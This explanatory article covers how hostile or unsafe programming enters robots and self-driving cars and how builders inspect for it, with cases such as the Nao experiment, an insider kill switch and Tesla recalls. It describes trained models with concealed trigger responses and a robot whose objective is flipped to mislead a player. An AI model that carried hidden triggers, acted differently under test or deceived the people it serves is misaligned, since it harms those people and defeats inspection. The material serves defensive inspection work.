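# Hostile programming in robots and autonomous vehicles: how it arises and how builders check for it

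## What hostile programming is and where in a machine it can sit

An autonomous robot or vehicle senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each movement. Examples include delivery robots, warehouse trucks, drones, robot dogs and self-driving cars. The university textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes their common pattern as a loop in which sensors collect data, software builds a picture of the surroundings and picks an action, motors carry out the action, and the result changes what the sensors pick up next. People determine in advance how each step will work by writing code, storing settings and training models on data. The code, settings and trained models together make up the machine's programming.

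Hostile programming is code, settings or trained weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) intended to make a machine act against its users, its owner or bystanders. Unsafe programming has similar effects, but nobody intended harm, so a bystander watching the machine may be unable to tell the two apart.

Tesla's "rolling stop" function is a real example of programming that was unsafe rather than hostile. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes the function, which was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, the company's software for passenger cars that drivers still had to supervise. It let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting first if seven conditions held. For example, the function had to be enabled in the driver's profile, every road into the junction had to have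 a limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had to detect no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla introduced the function through an over-the-air update in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and the company knew of no collisions. Tesla designed the function deliberately and with some care, and nothing in the filing suggests a wish to hurt anyone, but the company accepted that the function might raise the risk of a collision.

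### One command, from the tablet to the wheels

Suppose a nurse taps a tablet to send a hospital robot to Ward 6 with a box of medicines. The hospital is invented, but the kinds of software in this example are real.

The request probably goes to a server before it reaches the robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in such machines, sorts the parts into four layers and puts online services in the top one, along with shared maps, remote diagnostics and over-the-air updates. How much the server decides varies a good deal. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, the guide to an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, contrasts a "dumb robot" under a smart central dispatcher with a smart robot under a dumb one. If the dispatcher is the smart one, an inspector who examines only the robot may miss much of what controls it.

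The robot's laser scanner measures distances, its cameras record the corridor, and counters track how its wheels turn. Small programs called drivers translate the raw signals. They depend on calibration values, such as the height and angle of a camera on the body. These numbers are stored beside the code and change how it behaves without altering it. If the stored angle is wrong by a few degrees, distances computed from the picture will also be wrong, and someone reading the code will find no error.

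Perception software then turns the measurements into a description of the corridor. In Nav2 this is a cost map, a floor plan divided into square cells, each with a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. A trained model usually does the work of telling a person from a laundry trolley, so its weights determine the behaviour at this stage. Self-driving cars typically also have a module that forecasts where other road users will go, as *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes.

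Next the planner looks for a route, and for that it needs an objective: the quantity or rule by which the machine ranks its possible actions. A simple invented one would be

J = L + w × C

where L is the length of the route in metres, C adds up the cost of passing close to people, and w is a stored weight. The robot takes the route with the lowest J. The way through the waiting room has L = 40 and C = 10, and the way round the back has L = 60 and C = 0. With w = 3 the totals are 70 and 60, so the robot goes round the back. With w = 1 they are 50 and 60, and it drives through the waiting room. The code, the map and the people in the chairs are the same in both cases. Whoever can write that one number chooses the route.

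Maps and rules also affect the planner. Nav2 lets an operator mark keep-out zones, preferred lanes and speed limits on a copy of the map, and the software changes the robot's behaviour according to where it is. According to Nav2's *Navigation Servers*, a newer page of the same guide, configuration also determines at run time which planning and control methods the robot uses. Builders therefore can't tell which code will drive a machine just by knowing what code it contains.

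A controller follows the chosen route and keeps correcting speed and direction. It sends commands to control units, small computers that read sensors and operate motors or brakes. Each unit runs its own firmware, the software stored inside it. In a car, the units commonly exchange messages over a shared network called a CAN bus, as they do in *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments* (2025). The lower parts work much faster than the upper ones. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a drone, the 3D map refreshes about twice a second, the planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times, so the flight controller makes about 20 corrections between one plan and the next. A harmless plan can therefore lead to a harmful movement if the firmware carries it out wrongly, whether by mistake or because someone programmed it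 to.

The last part is the actuators, which are the motors, brakes and steering that move the machine. Feng and colleagues call this physical layer the last line of defence against physical harm. It is also the layer through which a software problem causes injury. They point out that a perception model that is benign on its own can become hazardous once somebody connects it to actuators.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that modular designs, which keep these stages separate, still predominate in self-driving. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the layout of an open-source self-driving system, has separate modules for sensing, maps, localization, perception, planning, control and the vehicle interface. But Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards models that learn the whole path from sensor data to action. A vision-language-action model, for example, turns camera images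 and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. One file of weights may then do the work of several modules, so an inspector can no longer compare each module's input with its output.

Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a newer design that includes both AI and rule-based planning. Several generators propose trajectories, and a selector checks them and picks one. In release 2.0.0, however, the operator chooses a single generator at launch, and the selector does not yet run. An inspector who relied only on the design would wrongly believe that the machine performs this check.

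### The hiding places

Each thing that fixes behaviour along this route is somewhere that hostile programming can sit. The examples in the table are all invented.

| Where it sits | What it might look like in the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Source code | The delivery program opens the medicine drawer for anyone who enters one fixed code. |
| Firmware in a control unit | After 5,000 operating hours the wheel controller weakens the brakes, so that the owner has to pay for a service visit. |
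| Calibration values | Somebody cuts the stored clearance around people from one metre to ten centimetres. |
| Trained weights | The model recognises people reliably unless they wear a badge with a particular pattern. |
| Maps and rules | An edited map no longer marks the operating theatre as a keep-out zone. |
| Remote commands | The server accepts a command, absent from the manual, that stops the robot outside a chosen room and turns on its microphone. |

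A review of the delivery program's source would have a fair chance of finding the drawer code and very little chance of finding the rest. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) makes a related point with a cash machine. If a programmer adds a condition that accepts the PIN 9999 with any card, a code reviewer will easily spot it. In a system that keeps its passwords in a file, a special password mixed with the legitimate ones is much harder to notice. Hostile programming is often easier to hide in data than in code, and modern robots carry far more data than a cash machine did in 1994.

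### Triggers and backdoors

Several of the invented examples do nothing until a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a date, a place, a word, an object in view or a movement. A backdoor is a concealed function that gives someone access or changes the machine's behaviour when the trigger occurs.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor more finely, into four parts: the input source (where the triggering value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock), the trigger that tests the value, the payload that runs once the test succeeds, and the privileged state that results. In the drawer example, the keypad is the input source, the comparison with the fixed code is the trigger, the jump past the normal identity check is the payload, and the open drawer with a stranger in front of it is the privileged state. A backdoor needs all four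 parts to work, so an inspector who first finds only one, perhaps a comparison with an unexplained constant, can then look for the others.

Their definition concerns access to something that should be off limits. Landwehr and colleagues use "trapdoor" for roughly that, and "logic bomb" or "time bomb" for code that lies dormant until an event or a date and then does damage. For machines that move, it makes sense to let "backdoor" cover both hidden access and dormant code, because a robot can be made to swerve when it sees a certain badge without giving anyone access to anything.

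A trigger does not prove concealment. The rolling stop had seven conditions, but it was listed in the driver's settings. Ordinary control software has many behaviours that run only when a condition is met, such as deploying an airbag in a crash.

### When an attack becomes programming

A machine can also misbehave when its programming is sound. Feng and colleagues discuss spoofing, in which an attacker feeds false signals to a sensor. False laser returns can impair a car's obstacle detection, and false satellite signals can corrupt its estimate of its position. Once the attacker stops transmitting, the machine is the same as it was before. They add that a chance reflection can cause the same perception failure as a hostile laser pulse, so the failure alone may not show that there was an attacker.

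An attack becomes programming when it leaves altered code, settings or weights behind. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and drives the hospital robot into a wall has carried out a live attack, but if he also raises the stored speed limit before logging off, he has programmed the robot. Landwehr and colleagues treated unauthorised changes to software in use as one way flaws enter a system. They traced nine of their fifty documented cases to the operating phase, though they warn that the fifty are not a representative sample.

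The distinction is less clear for machines that store what they sense. Suppose an attacker spoofs a robot's laser scanner for ten minutes while the robot is making its first map of a building. The map now contains a wall that does not exist, and the robot will plan around that wall for as long as the map stays in use. By the definition above, this is hostile programming, even though the attacker never directly changed a file. False data that ends up in the next model's training set also counts.

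A rough test is to cut the machine's outside connections, restart it in clean surroundings and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the likely cause is something stored in the machine or a worn part. If it stops, the cause is still uncertain. A trigger may be absent, or an intruder may have changed code only in working memory, in which case the restart erases both the change and the evidence of it. This is a reason to copy the memory before restarting.

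### Why intent cannot be read off the code

Hostile programming is defined partly by intent, which no one can establish by examining a file. For example, a program might open an encrypted connection from a robot to its manufacturer and let whoever is at the other end type commands. An engineer could use it to free a robot that has jammed in a lift or to look through the robot's cameras, and the code could be identical in both cases. A buyer who finds such a program, as researchers found a remote-access tunnel in the Unitree Go1 robot dog, can learn from the code what it permits but not why it is there.

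Landwehr and colleagues wrote that "characterizing intention is tricky" because a feature for remote debugging or maintenance may also be a trapdoor. Where they could tell, they classified such cases as intentional but non-malicious. Thomas and Francillon get somewhat further by comparing versions of a system, chiefly the one its developer had in mind, the one that exists and the one its user expects. A function that the developer put there and the user does not expect is a candidate backdoor. If the code contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, such as a comparison with a fixed password, they count the backdoor as intentional. If the path runs through what looks like a programming error but non-technical evidence points to intent, they call it a deniable backdoor and concede that it can't be distinguished from an accident on technical grounds.

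The explicit path shows that somebody meant the function to exist, but not that they meant harm. Thomas and Francillon report that manufacturers regard many backdoors as leftover debugging aids or as a way to update settings. They suggest checking the records of who changed which line and when, or comparing successive releases to see whether a change had a legitimate reason. Both methods help, but both depend on human judgement. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) requires intent, lack of consent and access before he will use the word. That may be the right standard for an accusation, but it is a poor one for an inspection, because an inspector who has only the machine to examine could never establish intent.

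So inspectors do better to check the machine for undeclared functions and for anything it does, declared or not, that can cause harm. A University of Waterloo lecture on program security recommends reading "and nothing else" into every specification, so a program that is meant to list files but also deletes them has failed, whatever its author intended. For the tunnel, an inspection report can state that the connection exists, that the manual omits it, that it reaches the cameras and the wheels, and that the owner cannot turn it off. Motive can be left to investigators, who can read emails and question people. Tesla's recall did not depend on motive either. The filing covers the function, its conditions and the risk, and that was enough to have the function disabled.

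### Faults and concealed behaviour

Even if inspectors set motive aside, they have to look for hostile programming differently from ordinary defects. Feng and colleagues write that safety work has traditionally dealt with random faults and unintended interactions, and security work with deliberate acts. The difference matters most in testing.

If a loose connector gives the hospital robot a 1% chance of swerving in any hour of driving, regardless of who is watching, the probability that it gets through 500 hours of testing without swerving is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. More hours of testing lower that probability further. If a programmer has instead set the robot to swerve on a date after delivery, it is certain to get through all 500 hours without swerving, and it would get through another 5,000 if its clock never reached that date.

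A software bug usually takes effect whenever its conditions occur. Landwehr and colleagues observe that the bugs that survive are more likely to be in rarely used parts of a program, where they can be as hard to find as malicious code. But nobody chose a bug's conditions to evade testing, whereas someone may have done so with concealed behaviour. For example, the software in some diesel cars recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test.

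Landwehr and colleagues concluded that spending more on code review and testing should be reasonably effective if most flaws are accidents. That spending is much less likely to help if the important flaws are malicious, because a programmer who knows how the review works may be able to disguise what he adds. For malicious flaws, they suggested hiring more trustworthy programmers and doing more penetration testing, in which people attack the system on purpose. To find such flaws in a robot or car, an inspector also has to vary anything a trigger might depend on, including the time and location, and examine the parts that no test has activated.

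## How hostile or unsafe programming gets into a machine

Someone who can edit a robot's objective may need to change only one line to turn the robot against the person it serves. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, using a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a player win a guessing game. The experiment is very small, but the paper gives the formula, so a reader can follow the arithmetic from the line of code to the robot's behaviour.

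### One line in a helpful robot

The game imitates the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Vanderelst and Winfield marked two spots on the floor of a 3 m by 2.5 m arena and treated them as buttons, one correct and one wrong. The player walks to one of them without knowing which is correct, but the experimenters tell the assistant. Both are Nao robots, which are humanoids 60 cm tall, and the player stands in for a human.

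About once a second the assistant's software runs three modules. The generation module lists five actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left one or point to the right one. The prediction module then works out where both robots would end up after each action. It assumes that the player is making for whichever button lies closest to her direction of travel, that she will go to any button the assistant points at, and that the two robots will stop if they come within half a metre of each other. Finally, the evaluation module scores each predicted outcome with the formula

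q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 on the wrong button itself, 0.5 at 25 cm from it, 0.92 at half a metre and practically 1 from a metre outwards. The software calculates q separately for the player and the assistant. One line then determines which of these numbers the assistant tries to make as large as possible:

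- helpful: q of the player
- selfish: q of the assistant
- aggressive: minus q of the player

The assistant carries out the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

Suppose the buttons are 2 m apart, the player is heading for the wrong one, and the robots' paths cross only if both go to the same button. The scores are then as follows.

| Assistant's action | Where the player ends up | Helpful score | Aggressive score |
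|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | On the wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | On the correct button | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | On the wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | On the wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button and get there first | Half a metre short of it | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The helpful robot points to the correct button. With the sign reversed, pointing there becomes the worst choice and three actions tie for best, including doing nothing. In the experiment, the aggressive robot stayed still and let the player lose. When the player started towards the correct button instead, the robot pointed to the wrong one and she changed course. The selfish robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did.

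All three versions used the same code for tracking the player, predicting her path and pointing. Winfield (2016) concluded in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, that ethical and unethical behaviour need "the same cognitive machinery".

The paper plots only three repetitions of each situation, and the player was programmed always to follow the assistant's pointing. A person who had lost twice on the robot's advice would probably stop taking it. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, and a desktop computer did the calculations, so the assistant had far better information than a home robot would have. The experimenters also had full access to the code. The experiment is good evidence that the change is small once a machine can predict what people will do, but it provides little evidence about how easily a real robot could deceive a real person.

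### Who can make such a change

Outside a laboratory, the main question is who has that access. Harmful programming gets into a machine by five main routes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | Access it needs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own interest | Normal control of design, code and updates | Real cases, in conventional cars and trains |
| An insider | An account that can add code to the product or its servers | A criminal conviction, for sabotage of company servers |
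| A supplier of code, data or models | Control of a component that the maker installs | A real case in general software; laboratory studies for poisoned models |
| An intruder after sale | A network connection, a service port or a stolen password | Researchers' demonstrations on production cars |
| A badly chosen objective | The same as the maker's, without any wish to harm | Recalls of cars that drivers had to supervise |

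A manufacturer can make a robot hostile without breaking into it, because its own engineers write the objective, choose the tests and sign the updates. The closest laboratory counterpart is the selfish version of the Nao robot. Vanderelst and Winfield expect that people may one day face robots that compete with them on behalf of whoever programmed the robots.

A hypothetical shop robot recommends kettles. It scores each one by how well it suits the customer, from 0 to 1, plus w times the shop's profit in pounds. A cheap kettle has a suitability of 0.9 and earns the shop £2, and an expensive one has a suitability of 0.6 and earns it £10. With w = 0.01, the scores are 0.92 and 0.70, so the robot recommends the cheap kettle. With w = 0.05, they are 1.00 and 1.10, so it recommends the expensive one, and the customer, who cannot see w, pays more for a kettle that suits her less.

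The documented cases concern conventional vehicles. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best known, and researchers have also reported undeclared functions in Fiat cars and in trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. Winfield's Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) mentions the Volkswagen scandal and concludes that no technical step would prevent a manufacturer from doing the same. Winfield thinks damage to a company's reputation is a strong deterrent, and that standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help manufacturers who want to behave well. This deterrent is weak, though, if nobody outside the company can examine its software.

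**The insider.** Davis Lu started work as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, in 2007. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company as Eaton, a power-management company, citing the news site Cleveland.com. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, and he began to sabotage those systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports that by August 2019 he had added code that ran in endless loops until servers crashed or hung, code that deleted his colleagues' profiles, and a kill switch that would lock out every user if his name disappeared from the company's directory.

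On 9 September 2019 the company dismissed Lu and disabled his credentials. The switch activated and disrupted the work of thousands of users around the world, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Lu attacked office servers, not robots, but the same code on a fleet server could stop every delivery robot in a hospital. The kill switch was set to go off when Lu no longer had an active account, so any ordinary test run while he kept his job would have missed it. Companies are supposed to disable a departing employee's account promptly, and in this case doing so set off the damage. A builder could look for such a switch by disabling each developer's account in a copy of the system and watching what happens.

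Reading the code would have been more likely to expose the switch. Lu named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing user accounts). It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for a company's software to depend on whether one particular developer still works there. A more careful saboteur would have chosen a less revealing name. Investigators also found evidence of Lu's intent outside the code, in his online searches for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly.

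Hostile code can enter a robot through its maker's suppliers, because few makers write all of their own software. They can download open-source packages such as Nav2 and Autoware, and motor controllers often come with firmware installed. A supplier, or someone who has gained a supplier's trust, can therefore reach many makers at once without going near their machines. In 2024, for example, an engineer discovered a backdoor in two releases of XZ Utils, a compression package found in many Linux systems. A contributor had planted it after about two years of useful maintenance work. The attack targeted general-purpose computers, but many robots also run Linux.

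Suppliers of training data and finished models can also hide hostile behaviour in a model's weights, which nobody can read like source code. The known examples in robots seem to come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers themselves poisoned the models.

Once a customer owns the machine, an outsider can try to reach it through its network connection, a service port or the server that manages the fleet. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee, an ordinary production car with a person driving it, over the mobile phone network. They rewrote the firmware of a chip that gave them a path to the car's CAN bus, then sent commands to components including the brakes. If they had meant harm, the altered firmware they left behind would have made this hostile programming as well as a live attack.

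Someone with authorized access may also alter a machine after sale. In the Robohub article, Winfield worries about robots whose ethical rules are stored in a file that users or support engineers can edit, since either might choose dangerous settings by mistake or on purpose. He recommends hard-coding the rules so that neither can change them. This removes an easy way to make the robot unsafe, but it also means the owner must wait for the maker to correct a bad rule.

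Winfield's greatest fear is an attacker who changes the settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. No such attack appears to have been documented. The Jeep demonstration makes it plausible that an attacker could take the first step of breaking into a car remotely, but two specialists needed a long time to prepare it.

### An objective that nobody meant to be harmful

Builders can also put unsafe programming into a machine openly, with the approval of everyone responsible for it. Tesla did this with its "rolling stop" function, which let cars go through some all-way stops without halting. Tesla's recall filing does not explain why the company wanted the function. Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, so Tesla's engineers may have wanted the car to drive more like a person.

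The seven conditions were a real attempt to keep the function safe, and the car would come to a complete stop if any of them failed. But two of them required that the software had detected no relevant road users nearby. If the software missed a cyclist, those conditions would be met and the car would roll on. A separate condition required enough visibility, which would help with a cyclist behind a hedge but not with one the cameras captured and the model failed to recognise.

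Tesla disabled the function, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Tesla and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), disagreed again a year later. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla about four concerns with the test version of Full Self-Driving and asked for a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists how long the car stood still at some stop signs, particularly when the junction was clear, and how it drove through lights that had been yellow for some time, went straight on from turn-only lanes, and adjusted its speed where the limit changed. The speed adjustment depended partly on an offset that the driver had set. Tesla recalled 362,758 cars but said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might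 be related, and of no injuries or deaths.

#### Aggressive driving modes

Tesla has since given drivers a choice between fixed driving profiles. One of them, "Mad Max", returned on 16 October 2025, according to the trade blog EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Tesla says it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Drivers soon wrote on social media that their cars were exceeding speed limits. About a week after the release, NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for more information. It also reminded drivers that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025).

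That inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that NHTSA opened on 7 October, before the mode returned. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

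In December the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. The definition of the alleged defect in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers traffic signals, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but does not mention speeding or driving profiles. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to supply part of its answer. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains that a different investigation, which the agency upgraded in March 2026, concerns cameras in poor visibility.

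The nearest thing to an investigation of speeding began on 9 October 2026 and concerns Tesla's robotaxis rather than its customers' cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The file covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. NHTSA opened it to decide whether to grant the petition, so the allegation remains unproven. As of November 2026, the agency had apparently not ordered a recall or opened a formal investigation into "Mad Max" itself.

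This leaves open how much a driver's choice should count. Drivers also had to enable the rolling stop in their profile settings, and Tesla still recalled it as a defect. A driver who picks "Mad Max" has been told that the car will go faster, but a cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to that. Drivers can also no longer set a maximum speed. Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* describes a test in which "Hurry" took the car to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone, and the driver could change profile or switch the system off but could not set a lower limit.

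In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to some drivers. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), include less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster profiles. That seems backwards, because a driver has less time to correct a mistake at higher speed.

According to the same notes, the car can slow down when it detects a speed camera. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and no longer slows there. Tesla has disclosed this function, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, and slowing for a camera is lawful. But anyone who used camera records to judge how fast these cars usually travel could underestimate their speed. An inspector would also have to measure speed away from cameras, in every profile.

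### Whether robots should have explicit ethics

The Nao experiment eventually changed Winfield's mind about building robots with explicit ethical rules. In his 2016 post, he still thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. By 2018, in the Robohub article, he had "very serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

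Winfield points out that to look after someone's interests, a robot has to predict what she will do and estimate what would be good for her. Whoever controls the robot can use those predictions to harm her instead. When a robot's ethics are explicit, a small number of rules also determine how it treats people, so an attacker knows what to change. Winfield thinks a robot without such rules would be far harder to turn into a weapon.

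He considered technical protection and found it insufficient. In 2016 he proposed that a robot should contact a secure server and receive a cryptographic ticket before it could use its ethics functions. In the paper with Vanderelst, a robot that gets no ticket shuts down. In the 2018 article it carries on without explicit ethics, so an attacker could remove the helpful behaviour by blocking the connection. Shutting down is safer for a robot that stands on the floor, but a car can't safely switch itself off on a motorway.

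Either way, the ticket shows at most that the rules are the approved ones. It doesn't protect against a maker who approved bad rules, and Winfield expects determined attackers to steal the keys. He and Vanderelst therefore conclude that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs regulation and legislation.

That conclusion is right about the maker, because a lock can't restrain the company that holds all the keys. But legal action often comes late. Lu was sentenced almost six years after his kill switch went off, and the rolling stop was in use for 15 months before Tesla decided to disable it. Regulators also can't act until someone finds the function, which takes engineering.

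The advice to leave explicit ethics out is less convincing, because a robot needs much of the same predictive ability just to be safe. A self-driving car has to predict where a pedestrian will step in order to avoid her. The hospital robot described earlier had no ethics module, only a planner that minimised J = L + w × C, the length of the route plus a weighted penalty for passing close to people. A single minus sign reverses its behaviour, as in the Nao experiment. With w = −3, the 40 m route through the waiting room scores 40 − 30 = 10, against 60 for the route round the back. Even if the waiting-room route were 80 m long, it would score 50 and the planner would still choose it, so the robot would travel an extra 20 m to get close to people.

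This reply works better for cars than for robots that advise or care for people. Hitting a pedestrian requires predicting only where she will be, whereas misleading the player required predicting how she would react to a gesture. A robot that only has to avoid collisions may not need the second kind of prediction. So Winfield's worry still partly applies to companion and assistant robots, because knowing a person's preferences and weaknesses adds new ways to harm her.

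Commenters on Winfield's post doubted that anyone would build a real robot with all its ethics in one value. One suggested a separate processor, wired directly to the motor controls, that would detect nearby people, predict the result of each pending command and cut power if someone would get hurt. An attacker who reversed the objective would also have to defeat this processor, but that would add little difficulty if the same password opened both. Another proposed combining the ethical score with a score for effectiveness, so that reversing the total would produce an incompetent robot instead of a dangerous one. However, anyone able to edit the code could reverse the ethical score alone.

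Keeping the objective in one place makes it easier to guard, an advantage missing from Winfield's argument. If a builder stores it in a single known file, a reviewer can compare that file in every release, and a new minus sign in a ten-line file is hard to overlook. When a robot's behaviour comes entirely from a trained model, there is no such line for a reviewer to check.

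## Turning "benign" into claims that can be checked

Comparing releases can't show that the approved objective was good or that the rest of the machine is harmless. A buyer wants to know both, and will probably just ask whether the robot is benign.

Nobody can test a claim as broad as "this machine is benign". It covers the programmers' motives, which are a matter for investigators, and everything the machine would do in any place and on any date, which is more than anyone can try. It's also unclear what would disprove the claim, since a robot that squeezes past a patient might be hostile, badly tuned or just in a narrow corridor.

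A builder can get further by replacing the word with narrower claims, each of which a single finding could disprove. Six of them cover most of what can go wrong:

1. The stated objective is acceptable to the people the machine serves or meets.
2. The code does nothing beyond its specification.
3. The machine runs that code.
4. Its trained models hold no concealed response.
5. Outsiders can reach it only through declared channels.
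6. If all this fails, the harm stays within a stated limit.

An undeclared radio link disproves the claim about channels, and a badge pattern that makes the robot swerve disproves the claim about trained models. The claims also depend on one another. Even a perfect review of the source code shows little about a robot that runs a different version. The limit on harm has to hold when everything else has failed, so the evidence for it can't rest on the same software. None of the six claims covers an operator who orders a sound robot to park across a fire exit.

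### What could hurt someone

The hospital robot described earlier can serve as an example if we assume it weighs 40 kg with its load and drives at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its kinetic energy at top speed is ½ × 40 × 1.5² = 45 joules, about the same as a 4.6 kg weight that has fallen one metre. At half that speed, it would be about 11 joules.

A hazard analysis lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, whatever the cause. The builder considers what would happen if each of the machine's functions occurred at the wrong moment, went too far or didn't occur at all. If the robot drives when it should be waiting, it may hit a patient on crutches. If it stops in a doorway, it may block a resuscitation team. If the drawer opens on the wrong ward, somebody may take another patient's medicine. The builder then estimates how bad each outcome would be and how often it might occur, and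 decides how to prevent it.

The 45 joules matter in only some of these cases. A frail patient who steps back from a slow robot and falls can break a hip without the robot touching them, and morphine can kill if the wrong person gets it.

### Who would want it to happen

A threat analysis starts from the same harms, but asks who might want each one and what access they would need.

| Harm | Who might want it | Access they would need |
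|---|---|---|
| The robot hits a patient at full speed | A developer with a grudge | Permission to add code to an update |
| The drawer opens for the wrong person | Someone who wants the drugs | The keypad code, or an account on the server |
| Every robot in the building stops in a doorway | An extortionist | Control of the server |
| The microphone records conversations on the ward | A stalker, or a company that sells data | A remote connection to the robot |
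| The brakes weaken after 5,000 hours | The maker, for the service fee | Its ordinary control of the firmware |

A hazard analysis and a threat analysis can treat the same event very differently. Suppose the laser scanner and the bumper switch each fail in one hour out of 10,000, independently of each other. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, so a hazard analysis might reasonably exclude that case. But someone who can edit the firmware can disable both at the same time, so a threat analysis has to include it.

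A maker who does this work honestly will probably fill in the first four rows of the table but is very unlikely to write the last one.

### What the standards ask for

Most of the relevant standards are for cars. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers functional safety, which roughly means keeping people safe when electrical or electronic parts go wrong. *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary that opens the standard, limits it to safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The standard covers risks from systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every car, and from random hardware failures, such as a broken wire (ISO, 2018). The first edition (ISO, 2011) left out nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

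ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera can miss a cyclist, or a specification can be wrong. The standard gives makers guidance on designing and testing against such weaknesses, and on what to do once the vehicles are in use. Tesla's "rolling stop" seems to belong here, because the software did what its designers had specified. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, as well as commands from a remote operator where these could create a hazard. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO has marked it for revision.

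ISO/SAE 21434 covers the excluded threats. The standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), describes how to manage cyber risks from a vehicle's first concept until its decommissioning. It focuses on processes and does not prescribe particular tools. Its central part is a threat analysis and risk assessment, according to driftsys' *ISO-21434*, an unofficial index entry. No law requires makers to follow the standard, although regulators increasingly expect them to.

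UN Regulation No. 155 has legal force in the countries that apply it. It sets out rules for approving a vehicle's cybersecurity and its maker's system for managing cybersecurity (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Under the Italian Type Approval Authority's procedure (2022), officials audit the management system and assess and test the vehicle type.

ISO 10218 doesn't fit the hospital's delivery robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers industrial robots in workplaces that the public can't enter. It calls for a risk assessment, safe design and functions such as protective stops, and the 2025 edition adds cybersecurity as far as it affects safety. The scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and hazards from the movement of mobile platforms. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is a closer fit. A catalogue entry for its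 revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, listed it as a final draft. The standard isn't intended for medical applications, so the hospital would have to find out whether delivering medicines counts as one.

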